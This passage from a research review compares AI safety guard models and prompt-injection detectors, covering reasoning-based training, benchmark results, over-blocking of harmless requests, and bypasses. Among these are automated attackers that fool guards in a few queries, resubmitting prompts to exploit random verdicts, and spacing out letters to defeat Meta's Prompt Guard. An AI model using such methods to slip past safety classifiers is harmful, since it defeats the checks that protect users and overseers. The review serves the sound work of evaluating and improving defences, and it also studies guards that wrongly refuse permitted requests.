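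The second stage concentrates on hard items. The fine-tuned guard judges each training item several times, with enough randomness that its analyses differ. An item counts as hard if some verdicts are right and others wrong. The researchers also trained three more guards on different parts of the data, because each found different items hard, and pooled the results. For the largest guard, this produced about 15,000 pairs of analyses, each pair containing one right and one wrong verdict on the same text.

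The guard then trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes a model more likely to produce the better of two outputs. If g is the good output and b the bad one, the loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(g \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(g \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(b \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(b \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

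p_ref is a frozen copy of the guard from the end of the first stage, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the guard raises the probability of g, relative to the frozen copy, by more than it raises that of b. The constant β controls how strongly the loss responds to these changes. The weight α runs from 0.8 to 1.2 and is higher for items the guard got wrong more often.

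### What GuardReasoner's scores measure

Liu and colleagues tested the guards on 13 benchmarks covering three tasks: judging prompts, judging responses and detecting refusals. The largest guard's F1 averaged 84.1 across the tasks, 20.84 points above Llama Guard 3, which has the same base model. They also claim a lead of 5.74 points over GPT-4o prompted to reason step by step (chain of thought). Their results table lists 84.09 and 78.62, a difference of 5.47, so 5.74 probably has two digits swapped.

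Llama Guard 3 is easy to beat on these tests because it was trained on a different definition of harm and was not designed to detect refusals. WildGuard, which averaged 82.0, is a fairer comparison because it shares most of GuardReasoner's training data but gives its verdicts without reasoning first.

The researchers mark five of the 13 benchmarks as containing adversarial prompts. Three of the five are WildGuardTest, scored once for each task. These are the F1 scores:

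| Benchmark | WildGuard | GuardReasoner, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, prompts | 70.8 | 78.8 |
| WildGuardTest, prompts | 88.9 | 89.2 |
| WildGuardTest, responses | 75.4 | 78.2 |
| WildGuardTest, refusals | 88.6 | 88.9 |
| HarmBench, responses | 86.3 | 85.5 |

The only large gain is on ToxicChat, and GuardReasoner had trained on that benchmark's training examples. The two guards score almost the same on WildGuardTest's prompts, which are the best test here of whether a guard can detect disguised harmful requests. Liu and colleagues nevertheless take the ToxicChat result as a sign of greater robustness to attacks.

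They also trained guards on the same four datasets without the explanations. With the 8-billion-parameter base model, average F1 was 67.5 after training on labels alone and 83.3 after fine-tuning on explanations. This 16-point gap isn't strong evidence for reasoning, because the label-only score is suspiciously low. A guard one eighth the size scored 74.7 after training on the same labels, and an 8-billion-parameter guard trained only on WildGuard's part of the data scored 78.9. The guard fine-tuned on explanations scored 1.4 points higher than WildGuard itself, and the DPO stage added another 0.7.

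The written analyses can also help people find mistakes in a benchmark. Three annotators read GuardReasoner's verdicts and explanations while rechecking a sample of the items it had apparently misjudged. After their corrections, its F1 on prompts rose from 81.1 to 89.9, while GPT-4o's with chain of thought rose from 78.0 to 81.3. The higher score is a poor basis for ranking guards, however, because the annotators rechecked only GuardReasoner's apparent errors and read only its explanations.

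### The same data with and without reasoning

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, ran a cleaner comparison at NVIDIA. They trained several guards from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same WildGuard data. One learned to give labels directly, and others learned to write an analysis first. The latter trained on explanations by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model that was given the correct labels. The researchers read 100 of the explanations, found repetition, rambling and explicit references to the supplied labels, and built filters to remove such cases.

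They tested the guards on nine sets of prompts and responses, and separately on custom policies, which are rules that the guard reads for the first time during the test. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over four runs:

| Training | Nine safety tests | WildGuardTest prompts | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 83.2 | 88.5 | 84.5 |
| Full explanations | 84.1 | 88.2 | 87.8 |
| One-sentence explanations | 84.1 | 88.6 | 85.4 |
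| Mixed training, reasoning on | 84.6 | 87.8 | 86.8 |
| Mixed training, reasoning off | 84.7 | 88.0 | 85.5 |

Reasoning added 0.9 points on the safety tests. Scores vary by less than that between runs of the same guard, so the gain is probably real, but it is far smaller than the gap between Liu and colleagues' two guards. On WildGuardTest's prompts, the guard with full explanations did no better than the one with labels only. In a repeat of the experiment with a smaller base model, Gemma 3 4B, reasoning raised the average by 2.3 points but lowered the score on WildGuardTest's prompts from 88.3 to 87.0.

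The gains came mostly from two benchmarks. F1 rose by 6.9 points on OpenAI's moderation test set and by 5.9 on responses from XSTest, which includes many harmless questions that sound dangerous. Sreedhar and colleagues describe these as harder, adversarial benchmarks, but Liu and colleagues list both as having no adversarial prompts, and neither consists of disguised harmful requests like those in WildGuardTest. Reasoning seems to have helped more with borderline content than with disguised requests.

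The result from mixed training is the hardest to reconcile with the hypothesis. The researchers gave one guard explanations for half of its training examples and only labels for the other half, with a marker to switch reasoning on or off. It scored as well with reasoning off as on. If spelling out the request were what helped, switching reasoning off should have lowered its score. Apparently the guard gained from learning to explain some of its verdicts, and kept that gain when it gave a verdict without reasoning first.

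Reasoning helped more on custom policies, where it added 3.3 points. Most of that gain came from a test in which the rules contradict what the guard learned in training, such as a policy that permits slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in a film. Full explanations raised F1 on that test from 81.8 to 88.2, while one-sentence explanations reached only 83.7. Guards may benefit from working through unfamiliar rules before applying them. But following a new rule is a different skill from resisting an attack, and F1 fell from 92.0 to 89.0 in the part of the policy tests that covers prompt injection.

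Reasoning guards also needed much less data. One trained on 5,000 randomly chosen explanations matched the one trained on the full set. The choice of examples may still matter, though. A reasoning guard trained on Aegis 2.0, a dataset with simpler and less disguised prompts, scored 83.4 on WildGuardTest's prompts, compared with 88.2 for the one trained on WildGuard's data. Part of that gap may arise because the two datasets define harm differently. A version trained on only 5,000 Aegis examples scored higher, at 87.0, which is hard to explain.

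### Seeing through a disguise or reacting to it

WildGuardTest's overall score combines plain and disguised prompts, so it could hide a gain on the disguised ones. Lin and colleagues report the two separately for Reflect-Guard. They took 1,000 prompts, half from WildGuard's training set and half from AdvBench, and had GPT-4o mini write a "reflection" of two to four sentences on each, naming any disguise, such as role-play or a fictional setting, and stating whether the underlying intent is harmful. They then fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 to write a reflection before its verdict, training a number of parameters equal to about 0.5% of the model's total.

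They also trained a version on the labels alone, which shows how much the reflections contribute. In the table, the share of harmless prompts flagged is calculated from the published precision and recall. The last column covers 282 ready-made jailbreak prompts from JailbreakBench, all harmful.

| Version of Llama Guard 3 | Disguised harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | JailbreakBench prompts flagged |
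|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 51.3% | 5% | 89.7% |
| Told to reflect, no training | 48.7% | 5% | 89.7% |
| Trained on labels only | 84.5% | 10% | 100% |
| Trained on reflections written without the labels | 84.8% | 12% | 98.9% |
| Trained on reflections written with the labels | 92.1% | 15% | 98.2% |

Asking the guard to reflect, without training it, did not help. Training it on a thousand labels raised recall on disguised prompts by 33 points, and adding reflections to the training raised it by another 8. The 8-point gain disappeared when GPT-4o mini wrote the reflections without seeing the labels. On JailbreakBench, the guard trained only on labels did slightly better than either guard trained with reflections.

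On disguised prompts, the reflections raised recall but also caused more false alarms, lowering precision from 78.9% to 71.0%. On plain prompts, they instead raised precision by 1.6 points and lowered recall by 4.4. Lin and colleagues argue that a simple change of threshold would have moved both groups in the same direction, so the guard must have learned something specific to disguises.

That is a fair inference, but the guard may have learned to treat a disguise as a sign of harm. Its new false alarms included a request to act as an editor and review a controversial academic article, and a story about a cybersecurity competition. Both look like jailbreaks but are harmless. If so, the guard depends on surface features about as much as before, but reacts to different ones. The training data may have encouraged this, since 773 of the 1,000 prompts were harmful and the reflections drew attention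 to the disguise. WildGuard's developers had used almost equal numbers of harmful and harmless disguised prompts to prevent the same problem.

The results come from a single training run, and the researchers estimate that another run could shift F1 by one or two points. The difference in overall F1 between the label-only version (86.0) and the full method (84.2) could therefore be due to chance. The 8-point gain in recall on disguised prompts is less likely to be.

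### Logical rules over category scores

In *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024), "reasoning" means using logical rules to combine scores from existing classifiers, rather than writing an analysis. The classifiers score categories such as self-harm or sexual content. One rule might be that instructions for self-harm imply self-harm, and another that self-harm implies unsafe content.

Each rule R_j has a weight w_j. The guard considers every possible assignment μ of true or false to the categories and to "unsafe", and gives each assignment a value:

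$$F(\mu) = \prod_i p_i^{\mu_i}(1-p_i)^{1-\mu_i}\;\exp\!\Big(\sum_{j:\,\mu \text{ satisfies } R_j} w_j\Big)$$

Here p_i is the classifiers' probability for item i, and μ_i is 1 if the assignment makes that item true and 0 otherwise. The product is large when the assignment agrees with the classifiers, and the exponential is large when the assignment satisfies the rules. The probability that the text is unsafe is the total value of all assignments in which "unsafe" is true, divided by the total value of all assignments. In one example, the classifiers rated a harmful text 0.48, just under a threshold of 0.5, and the rules raised this to 0.63.

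The number of assignments doubles with each added category. Kang and Li therefore group related categories and apply the rules to one group at a time, which cuts the time for this step by about 94%. The rules add little to the total running time, which is 1.35 seconds per text, compared with 1.34 for the same classifiers without rules.

R²-Guard flagged an average of 98.7% of harmful AdvBench prompts altered by six kinds of attack, compared with 74.7% for a system that took the highest score from the same classifiers. Part of the improvement comes from a general tendency to flag more, since the rules also raised detection of unaltered AdvBench prompts from 88.3% to 100%. AdvBench has no harmless prompts, so it can't be used to measure false alarms. But the rules also helped distinguish safe texts from unsafe ones. On six datasets that contain both, a score combining precision and recall over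 all thresholds rose from 0.82 to 0.87.

The rules use only the category scores they receive, so they help when a disguise lowers some scores but leaves others high enough to raise suspicion. If a disguise brings every score close to zero, the rules have almost no sign of an attack to use.

### A verdict that comes before the explanation

*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes an Alibaba guard that gives its verdict before any explanation. Its first token identifies either a type of risk or "safe", and the probability of that token serves as a confidence score. Operators can stop there for a fast answer or let the model continue writing to get an explanation. Its 2.8 million training examples include explanations that one large language model wrote and another checked.

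A language model generates text in order, so an explanation written after the verdict cannot change it. It can improve the verdict only through training, as in the guard that Sreedhar and colleagues ran with reasoning off.

Qi and colleagues attacked the 8-billion-parameter version with the automated attacker they had built to train DARWIN-Guard. The attacker could query the guard up to 60 times per instruction and received its response each time. It got the guard to label a still-harmful prompt safe for 99.2% of the HarmBench instructions, after an average of 3.7 queries, and for 96.7% of those in AdvBench.

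Qi and colleagues used the guard's initial verdict without generating the explanation, so the guard was not reasoning when they attacked it. At most, their result shows that training on explanations did not make the immediate verdict hard to evade. But six older attack programs were somewhat less successful against YuFeng-XGuard than against Qwen3Guard. TAP, the weakest of them, succeeded on 44.2% of HarmBench instructions against YuFeng-XGuard and 58.7% against Qwen3Guard, while for the strongest of the six the difference was only 1.5 points.

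The same caution applies to fixed benchmarks. YuFeng-XGuard caught an average of 89.0% of harmful prompts across nine test sets, compared with 84.7% for Qwen3Guard. All of that lead comes from S-Eval, where the scores were 92% and 52%. Alibaba's researchers had used S-Eval as a main source of training data for YuFeng-XGuard and adopted S-Eval's list of harms. On the other eight sets, the two guards were practically tied, at 88.6% and 88.8%.

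### More reasoning about the same text

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025, reasons before its verdict. The developer supplies a written policy with each text, and the model works out how the policy applies. It therefore depends more on reasoning at run time than most guards, which learn their main definition of harm from labelled examples. The custom-policy results suggest that this is a sensible use of reasoning, although they come from other models.

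In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) tested whether more reasoning makes the verdicts of gpt-oss models steadier. Many chatbots look up documents and add them to the user's prompt before answering, so the researchers added five harmless Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful prompts and counted how often a guard changed its verdict. They tested three versions of Llama Guard and two sizes of gpt-oss, the general-purpose models from which OpenAI developed gpt-oss-safeguard. They instructed the gpt-oss models to act as guards.

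On average, the added text changed 10.9% of verdicts on prompts and 8.4% of verdicts on responses. Of the changed verdicts on prompts, 72% went from correct to wrong. Nobody had designed the added text to mislead a guard, so this tests resistance to distraction rather than to attack. A reasoning guard ought to do well on it, because stating what the user wants should separate the request from the text around it.

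The researchers then switched the larger gpt-oss model from low to high reasoning effort. The share of verdicts that changed fell by about 0.5 percentage points for prompts and 1.5 for responses. The improvement for prompts was small partly because the model was already the steadiest of the five on prompts, with about 3% of its verdicts changing. Half a point is roughly a sixth of those changes. High effort also made the remaining changes less likely to go in the harmful direction, but most still did.

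This experiment compared more reasoning with less, so it can't show how the model would do with none. High effort also caused a new kind of failure in the smaller gpt-oss model. In about 20% of cases it ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict, and She and colleagues left it out of the results. An operator would have to decide whether to block such texts, which could stop harmless ones, or pass them, which could let attacks through.

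### What reasoning costs

A guard checks every message, so even a short analysis adds up. These are the published costs for guards with 8 billion parameters:

| Guard | Tokens written per check | Average time per check |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, labels only | 17 | 14 ms |
| Liu and colleagues, GuardReasoner | 260 | 36 ms |
| Sreedhar and colleagues, labels only | not given | 19 ms |
| Sreedhar and colleagues, one sentence of reasoning | about 15, plus the verdict | 26 ms |
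| Sreedhar and colleagues, full reasoning | about 300, plus the verdict | 51 ms |

The two groups used different hardware, so only the comparisons within each group mean much. GuardReasoner generated 15 times as many tokens as its label-only counterpart and took 2.6 times as long. In the NVIDIA experiment, full reasoning increased the time by 171%, while one sentence of reasoning increased it by 35%. Training GuardReasoner also took about 43% more computing time than training on labels alone.

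The times understate how long a user waits. An ordinary graphics processor can't generate 260 tokens with a model of this size in 36 milliseconds. The figures are averages over many texts that the system processed at once, so they measure how many checks the hardware can complete in a given time, and a single check takes much longer. If a chatbot waits for a prompt guard before it begins to answer, the user waits for the whole check.

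Lin and colleagues say the extra 50 to 100 tokens their guard writes take negligible compute next to the base model's generation. But Llama Guard 3 normally writes only a label and perhaps a category, so adding a reflection makes its output many times longer. One sentence of analysis did as well as fifteen on NVIDIA's safety tests, and mixed training did as well with no analysis at all, so an operator with a fixed policy has little reason to use a long analysis.

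### Attackers who target the reasoning

The published tests of GuardReasoner, the NVIDIA guards and Reflect-Guard all used fixed prompts, so the scores don't measure how well these guards resist an attacker who revises a prompt after seeing the guard's analysis.

Kang and Li came closer by training a smaller model to imitate R²-Guard, using the copy's weights to search for suffixes that would lower its unsafe score, and then trying those suffixes on the real guard. R²-Guard still flagged 97.3% of the prompts. However, they adapted the attack only to the copy, and an attack that works on a copy may fail on the original. The search was also limited to suffixes, which leave the harmful request itself unchanged. Two other programs, PAIR and TAP, reworded the requests and reduced detection further, although Kang and Li note that some of the rewritten requests were less harmful. Because R²-Guard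 combines scores by rule, the test is also weak evidence about guards that reason in words.

In *Strong but Brittle*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) subverted written reasoning with success rates of up to 90%. They attacked models that reason about safety while answering users themselves, not separate guards.

Reflect-Guard's mistakes suggest that a guard can reason about a request's intent and still misjudge it. When Reflect-Guard missed a harmful prompt in WildGuardTest, its reflection typically described the intent as educational or benign. Four of the five JailbreakBench prompts it missed came from PAIR and had elaborate fictional or educational settings. An attacker who could read the reflections would learn which descriptions of a request the guard tends to accept.

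Randomness may also help an attacker. Many reasoning models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different analyses and different verdicts. GuardReasoner's second training stage uses this variation to find hard samples. When Sreedhar and colleagues had a reasoning guard judge its own training prompts four times each, it got about 15% of them wrong at least once. If a service runs its guard with this randomness, an attacker may get a blocked prompt through by sending it again unchanged. Reflect-Guard avoids this by always choosing the most probable next token, so the same prompt always gets the same verdict.

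## How many harmless requests does adversarial training block?

After training on written reflections, Reflect-Guard caught more disguised attacks but also flagged three times as many harmless prompts. Any guard trained on attacks runs a similar risk, and how many harmless requests it blocks depends largely on the harmless examples in its training data. WildGuard, which trained on nearly equal numbers of harmful and harmless disguised prompts, caused almost no false refusals in its test. In a later experiment, a guard trained with disguises only on harmful prompts blocked nearly a fifth of a set of everyday questions.

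### Learning the disguise instead of the intent

A guard learns whatever features of a text predict its label in the training data, even if they have nothing to do with harm. Suppose 1,000 training prompts give the chatbot a character to play, and 950 of them are harmful. A guard can be right about 95% of these prompts by flagging them all, whatever they ask for. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The shortcut works in training, but it blocks a novelist who asks for a villain's speech. Adversarial training can make the problem worse because it adds many harmful prompts with this framing.

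Detectors can also rely on single words as shortcuts. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) examined ProtectAI v2, then one of the best open detectors of prompt injections. Given a question about whether it was safe to ignore a warning in some code, the detector put an extremely high weight on the word "ignore" and labelled the question an injection. The word is a good clue in a collection of attacks, because injections often tell a model to ignore its earlier instructions, but it is unreliable in ordinary text.

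In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found similar clues in a simple classifier that gives each word a readable weight. Words such as "disregard", "instructions" and "hidden" weighed heavily towards "injection". The classifier gave a 0.85 probability of injection to a request for help writing instructions to protect a legal research tool from manipulation. Framing also affected a more capable detector, which flagged 59% of harmless security-related prompts that assigned a persona, set up a fictional scene or ordered the model to run something, compared with 25% of those that did not.

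### A test built from trigger words

Li and Liu built NotInject to measure this problem. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of injections and in a collection of ordinary prompts, and picked those that ranked much higher among the injections. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words, which left 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless prompts, a third with one trigger word, a third with two and a third with three. The researchers checked the prompts by hand.

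The table shows how often several detectors flagged these prompts, other harmless prompts and real attacks:

| Detector | NotInject prompts flagged | Other harmless prompts flagged | Attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
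| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

Meta's first Prompt Guard flagged all but three of the NotInject prompts, but it also flagged most other harmless prompts, so trigger words were only part of the problem. Their effect is clearer in ProtectAI v2, which flagged 24% of the prompts with one trigger word and 54% of those with three.

Li and Liu describe ProtectAI v2's result as close to random guessing. That comparison is not very meaningful, because a detector that never flags anything gets a perfect score on NotInject. Llama Guard 3 got a nearly perfect score, with one false alarm, but it caught only 28% of the attacks.

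Guards trained to judge harm in general are less sensitive to these words. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), WildGuard flagged 0.9% of NotInject prompts with one trigger word and 2.7% of those with three. The rate rose from zero to 3.5% for Qwen3Guard and from 1.8% to 10.6% for IBM's Granite guard.

### PIGuard's remedy

InjecGuard is Li and Liu's own detector, a small encoder trained on about 61,000 harmless texts and 15,700 injections. It took the name PIGuard in the final version of the paper, *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The original paper measures what happened when the researchers added more attacks to the training data, and then harmless prompts to offset them:

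| Training data | NotInject prompts flagged | Other harmless prompts flagged | Attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic collection | 24.8% | 21.5% | 70.2% |
| Plus 435 injections in less common formats | 35.7% | 18.6% | 76.0% |
| Plus harmless prompts with trigger words | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

Adding 435 injections, less than 1% of the training data, raised recall by six points but also raised false alarms on NotInject by eleven points. A developer who checked only ordinary harmless prompts would have missed this increase, because false alarms on those prompts fell.

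To find the guard's shortcuts, the researchers fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the guard flagged pointed to a shortcut. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 harmless prompts using random combinations of the flagged tokens, and the researchers retrained the guard from scratch with these prompts added to its training data. Retraining from scratch was important because the existing guard, when only fine-tuned on the new data, still flagged 31.9% of the prompts in NotInject.

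Reducing false alarms can lower recall, even with the method Li and Liu call "Mitigating Over-defense for Free". When they added 2,000 prompts instead of 1,000, false alarms on NotInject fell further, to 7.4%, but recall dropped from 77.4% to 71.1%. They chose 1,000 because it gave the best average on the test sets, which slightly inflates the reported result.

They also stress that the method needs no special dataset of harmless look-alikes. But GPT-4o-mini wrote both the added training prompts and the NotInject prompts, using the same instructions and the same pattern of one, two or three trigger words, so some of the improvement on NotInject comes from training on very similar prompts.

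PIGuard did much worse on the harmless data that tools return to an AI agent, such as calendar entries and bank records. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested it on such outputs from a set of simulated tasks called AgentDojo, and it flagged 29.5% of them. Because an agent reads several outputs per task, and one false alarm can stop it, PIGuard would have blocked 59.8% of the tasks. It scored a short message confirming a password change as almost certainly an injection. The two versions of Prompt Guard 2, which Meta trained with a loss function meant to reduce false alarms, flagged 0.6% and 0% of the outputs.

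*LongPIBench* (2026) found that Prompt Guard 2 flagged between 41% and 95% of harmless long documents, depending on the task. One possible reason is that it reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so longer documents must be split into pieces. If one flagged piece is enough to flag the whole document, a longer document has more chances of causing a false alarm. DataSentinel, a detector trained in a minimax game against attacks, flagged 54% to 100% of the same documents. *PIShield* (2025) also found extremely high false positive rates for DataSentinel on long texts, so adversarial training doesn't prevent these false alarms.

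### DARWIN-Guard without its harmless prompts

The clearest recent evidence on harmless training data comes from DARWIN-Guard, whose automated attacker disguised harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. Qi and colleagues repeated the training without these disguised harmless prompts, and then without any harmless prompts at all. The table gives the share of harmless requests that each version let through:

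| Training data | PIQA | JailbreakBench, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Full mix | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| No disguised harmless prompts | 81.5% | 59.0% |
| No harmless prompts | 58.2% | 25.0% |

PIQA consists of questions about everyday physical tasks, which a guard should not block. When trained without the disguised harmless prompts, the guard blocked 18.5% of these questions, even though its training data still included plain harmless prompts.

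Unsafe recall rose in both reduced versions. Qi and colleagues caution that this may come from more conservative filtering rather than better recognition of intent. When every training example is harmful, a guard can lower its loss by assigning a higher probability to "unsafe" regardless of the text. Ranking by recall alone would therefore put the version that blocks 75% of JailbreakBench's harmless requests above the one that blocks 20%.

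The full version did better on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones for contrast. It blocked 2.4% of the harmless prompts, while YuFeng-XGuard blocked 6.0%. DARWIN-Guard had an advantage here because its harmless training prompts came from OR-Bench, a similar collection.

Neither XSTest nor PIQA tests harmless prompts with the elaborate framing that attacks use. WildGuardTest contains such prompts, but Qi and colleagues report only recall on it, which measures the share of harmful prompts caught. It is still unclear how often DARWIN-Guard blocks odd but innocent requests, such as a novelist's.

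### Harmless look-alikes from the wrong source

Adding harmless examples to the training data helps most with prompts that resemble them. Shire and Kim tested this with harmless prompts about security and AI instructions. They wrote 600 and took 872 from public collections, choosing them by topic rather than by whether a detector flagged them. A detector that scored an F1 of 98.8 on ordinary test data flagged 48.1% of the prompts they wrote and 31.4% of the public ones.

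The researchers then added 419 harmless look-alikes to the training data, written in much the same style as their own test prompts. False alarms on those test prompts fell to 0.1%, but on the public prompts they fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%. For a second, smaller detector, false alarms on the public prompts fell from 46.1% to 39.0%. Varying the number of look-alikes between 100 and 419 made no consistent difference.

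Shire and Kim did not try adding look-alikes from public collections, which is the obvious next step. Their result is still a warning about tests like NotInject, because the same model can easily write both the training examples meant to fix the problem and the test. The 31% is not an estimate for ordinary traffic, since most people's prompts aren't about security.

### When attacks are rare

Even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms when nearly all traffic is harmless. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks, and can choose between two hypothetical guards. One has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and the other has 98% recall and a 2% false positive rate.

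| | First guard | Second guard |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged, of 1,000 | 950 | 980 |
| Harmless prompts flagged, of 999,000 | 9,990 | 19,980 |
| Share of flagged prompts that are attacks | 8.7% | 4.7% |

The second guard catches 30 more attacks and raises 9,990 more false alarms, or 333 for each extra attack. It would look better on a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, because its recall is three points higher and its false positive rate is only one point higher.

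Shire and Kim made the same calculation for their best detector, which wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts in its ordinary test. If one prompt in 10 were an attack, 89% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks. That share would fall to 7% if only one prompt in 1,000 were an attack.

Whether catching more attacks justifies the false alarms depends on what a missed attack could do and what happens to a flagged prompt. A service that guards against help with weapons may accept hundreds of false alarms per attack, while one that answers questions about train times probably wouldn't. False alarms do less harm if a flagged prompt gets a second check instead of a refusal. Attackers can also trigger false alarms deliberately, for example by planting suspicious text in a document that someone else's AI agent needs to read.

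### False refusals in complete systems

A guard's false positive rate can overstate how many more harmless requests go unanswered because of it, since the chatbot might have refused some of them anyway. Developers can measure the extra refusals by running the chatbot with and without the guard. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that filtering prompts with Llama Guard 3 raised the rate of false refusals by 95% relative to Llama 3 alone. A 95% increase could be a rise from 1% to about 2% or from 10% to nearly 20%. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) gives absolute rates for borderline requests about cybersecurity. The system wrongly refused 2% of them when Llama Guard 3 checked only responses, and 10% when it checked prompts as well.

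In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) put a filter called Jev in front of a small chatbot with 1.5 billion parameters. They do not describe Jev as adversarially trained, so their result shows the trade-off of filtering in general. The share of 720 harmful prompts that got an answer fell from 73.2% to 2.4%, but refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts rose from 1.2% (3 prompts) to 10.8% (27 prompts).

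The researchers then tried a more lenient setup. Jev blocked a prompt outright only if its score was at least 0.9, instead of 0.5. For scores from 0.3 to 0.9, the chatbot wrote an answer and Jev checked that. Refusals of harmless prompts fell to 4.0%, while answers to harmful ones rose to 5.6%. The fall in refusals came entirely from the higher threshold. Checking the answers undid part of it, because the check stopped six answers to harmless prompts as well as seven to harmful ones. Without that check, the system would have refused only 1.6% of the harmless prompts and answered 6.5% of the harmful ones.

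An average false-positive rate can also hide large differences between users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes guards that Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks, especially those seeking dangerous scientific help. The guards wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, which has much harder questions. A working chemist might therefore be blocked far more often than a school pupil. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the mistakes occurred partly because the guards lacked the knowledge to tell advanced chemistry from dangerous chemistry.

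### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold is the easiest remedy. It worked for Jev because most of the harmless prompts it blocked scored between 0.5 and 0.9, and only one scored higher. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would help Shire and Kim's best detector much less, because it gave 32% of the harmless security-related prompts a score of at least 0.9 and 63% a score of at most 0.1.

The researchers trained the detector five times and never found a threshold that kept F1 on ordinary test data at 95 or more while flagging at most 10% of the public prompts. The lowest false positive rate they could reach while keeping F1 that high averaged 22.6%.

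Calibration did not help either. Calibrating a guard means rescaling its scores so that, for instance, about 80% of the texts scored 0.8 are attacks. The standard method keeps the texts in the same order, so a harmless prompt that scored higher than most attacks still does afterwards. Calibrated scores are easier to interpret, but only further training or a different model can change which texts the guard ranks wrongly.

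### Comparing guards at the same false positive rate

Guards with different false positive rates are hard to compare, because a guard can raise its recall by flagging more texts. A fairer method is to set each guard's threshold so that it flags the same share of harmless texts, such as 1%, and then compare recall.

The choice can change the verdict completely. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught nearly three quarters of the injections in one set of AgentDojo outputs, but it also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs. When Liu raised the threshold until it flagged only 1% of them, it caught 2.1% of the injections. The table compares three detectors at that rate on AgentDojo, on simulated customer-service data from τ-bench, and on BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code with planted instructions:

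| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

PIGuard and Horizon-Labs each did best on the kind of text they were trained on. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 texts from BIPIA, though not the attacks in this test. Horizon-Labs was trained on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions, which resemble what an agent reads.

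These figures somewhat overstate performance, because Liu chose each threshold using the same harmless texts used in the test. An operator has to set the threshold in advance, using harmless texts that resemble the service's own traffic. At its default threshold, ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages, 1.2% of business emails and 66.9% of the harmless outputs from τ-bench.

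## Why did spaced-out letters defeat Meta's Prompt Guard?

Meta's first Prompt Guard flagged nearly every harmless prompt in Li and Liu's test, yet an attacker could get harmful text past it by putting spaces between the letters. Meta had trained the guard on a large collection of attacks, but apparently few or none used spaced-out letters. Meta eventually repaired the guard by changing both its training data and how it processes text.

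### A small guard with three labels

Meta released Prompt Guard in July 2024. Its main network has 86 million parameters, and another 192 million store an embedding (a list of numbers) for each token in its vocabulary. Meta built it by fine-tuning Microsoft's mDeBERTa on harmless web text, ordinary prompts, public collections of attacks, synthetic injections and attacks from red-teaming earlier versions.

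Meta's model card for the guard, *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024), describes three labels: "benign", "jailbreak" and "injection". A "jailbreak" explicitly tries to override a model's instructions. "Injection" is much broader and covers any out-of-place instruction aimed at a language model. Meta advised developers to use both attack labels on web pages and other outside content, but only the jailbreak label on users' messages, because users are supposed to give instructions.

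The guard caught 97.5% of jailbreaks from a dataset Meta had kept out of training, and wrongly flagged 3.9% of harmless texts. Meta also warned that attackers could use the public weights to design attacks against the guard.

### How the researchers found the weakness

The security company Robust Intelligence, now part of Cisco, did use the public weights. In *Bypassing Meta's LLaMA Classifier* (2024), published on July 29, the company compared each token's embedding in Prompt Guard with the same token's embedding in mDeBERTa. It measured the change as a mean absolute error:

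$$\text{change}(t) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left|\,e_i^{\text{guard}}(t) - e_i^{\text{base}}(t)\,\right|$$

Here e(t) is the embedding of token t, and d is how many numbers it contains. The embeddings of words such as "poem", "passage" and "news" had changed most. "Poem" features in a known attack that asks a chatbot to repeat the word forever. The embeddings of single English letters had hardly changed.

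This suggested that the guard had learned little about single letters. The company spaced out the letters of 450 harmful prompts and removed the punctuation, counting an attack as successful if the guard labelled the altered prompt benign. Detection fell from 100% to 0.2%, or one prompt. The attack needed only one attempt per prompt. The researchers used the weights to find the trick, but an attacker can use it without any access to the guard.

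### Why a large model can read what the guard can't

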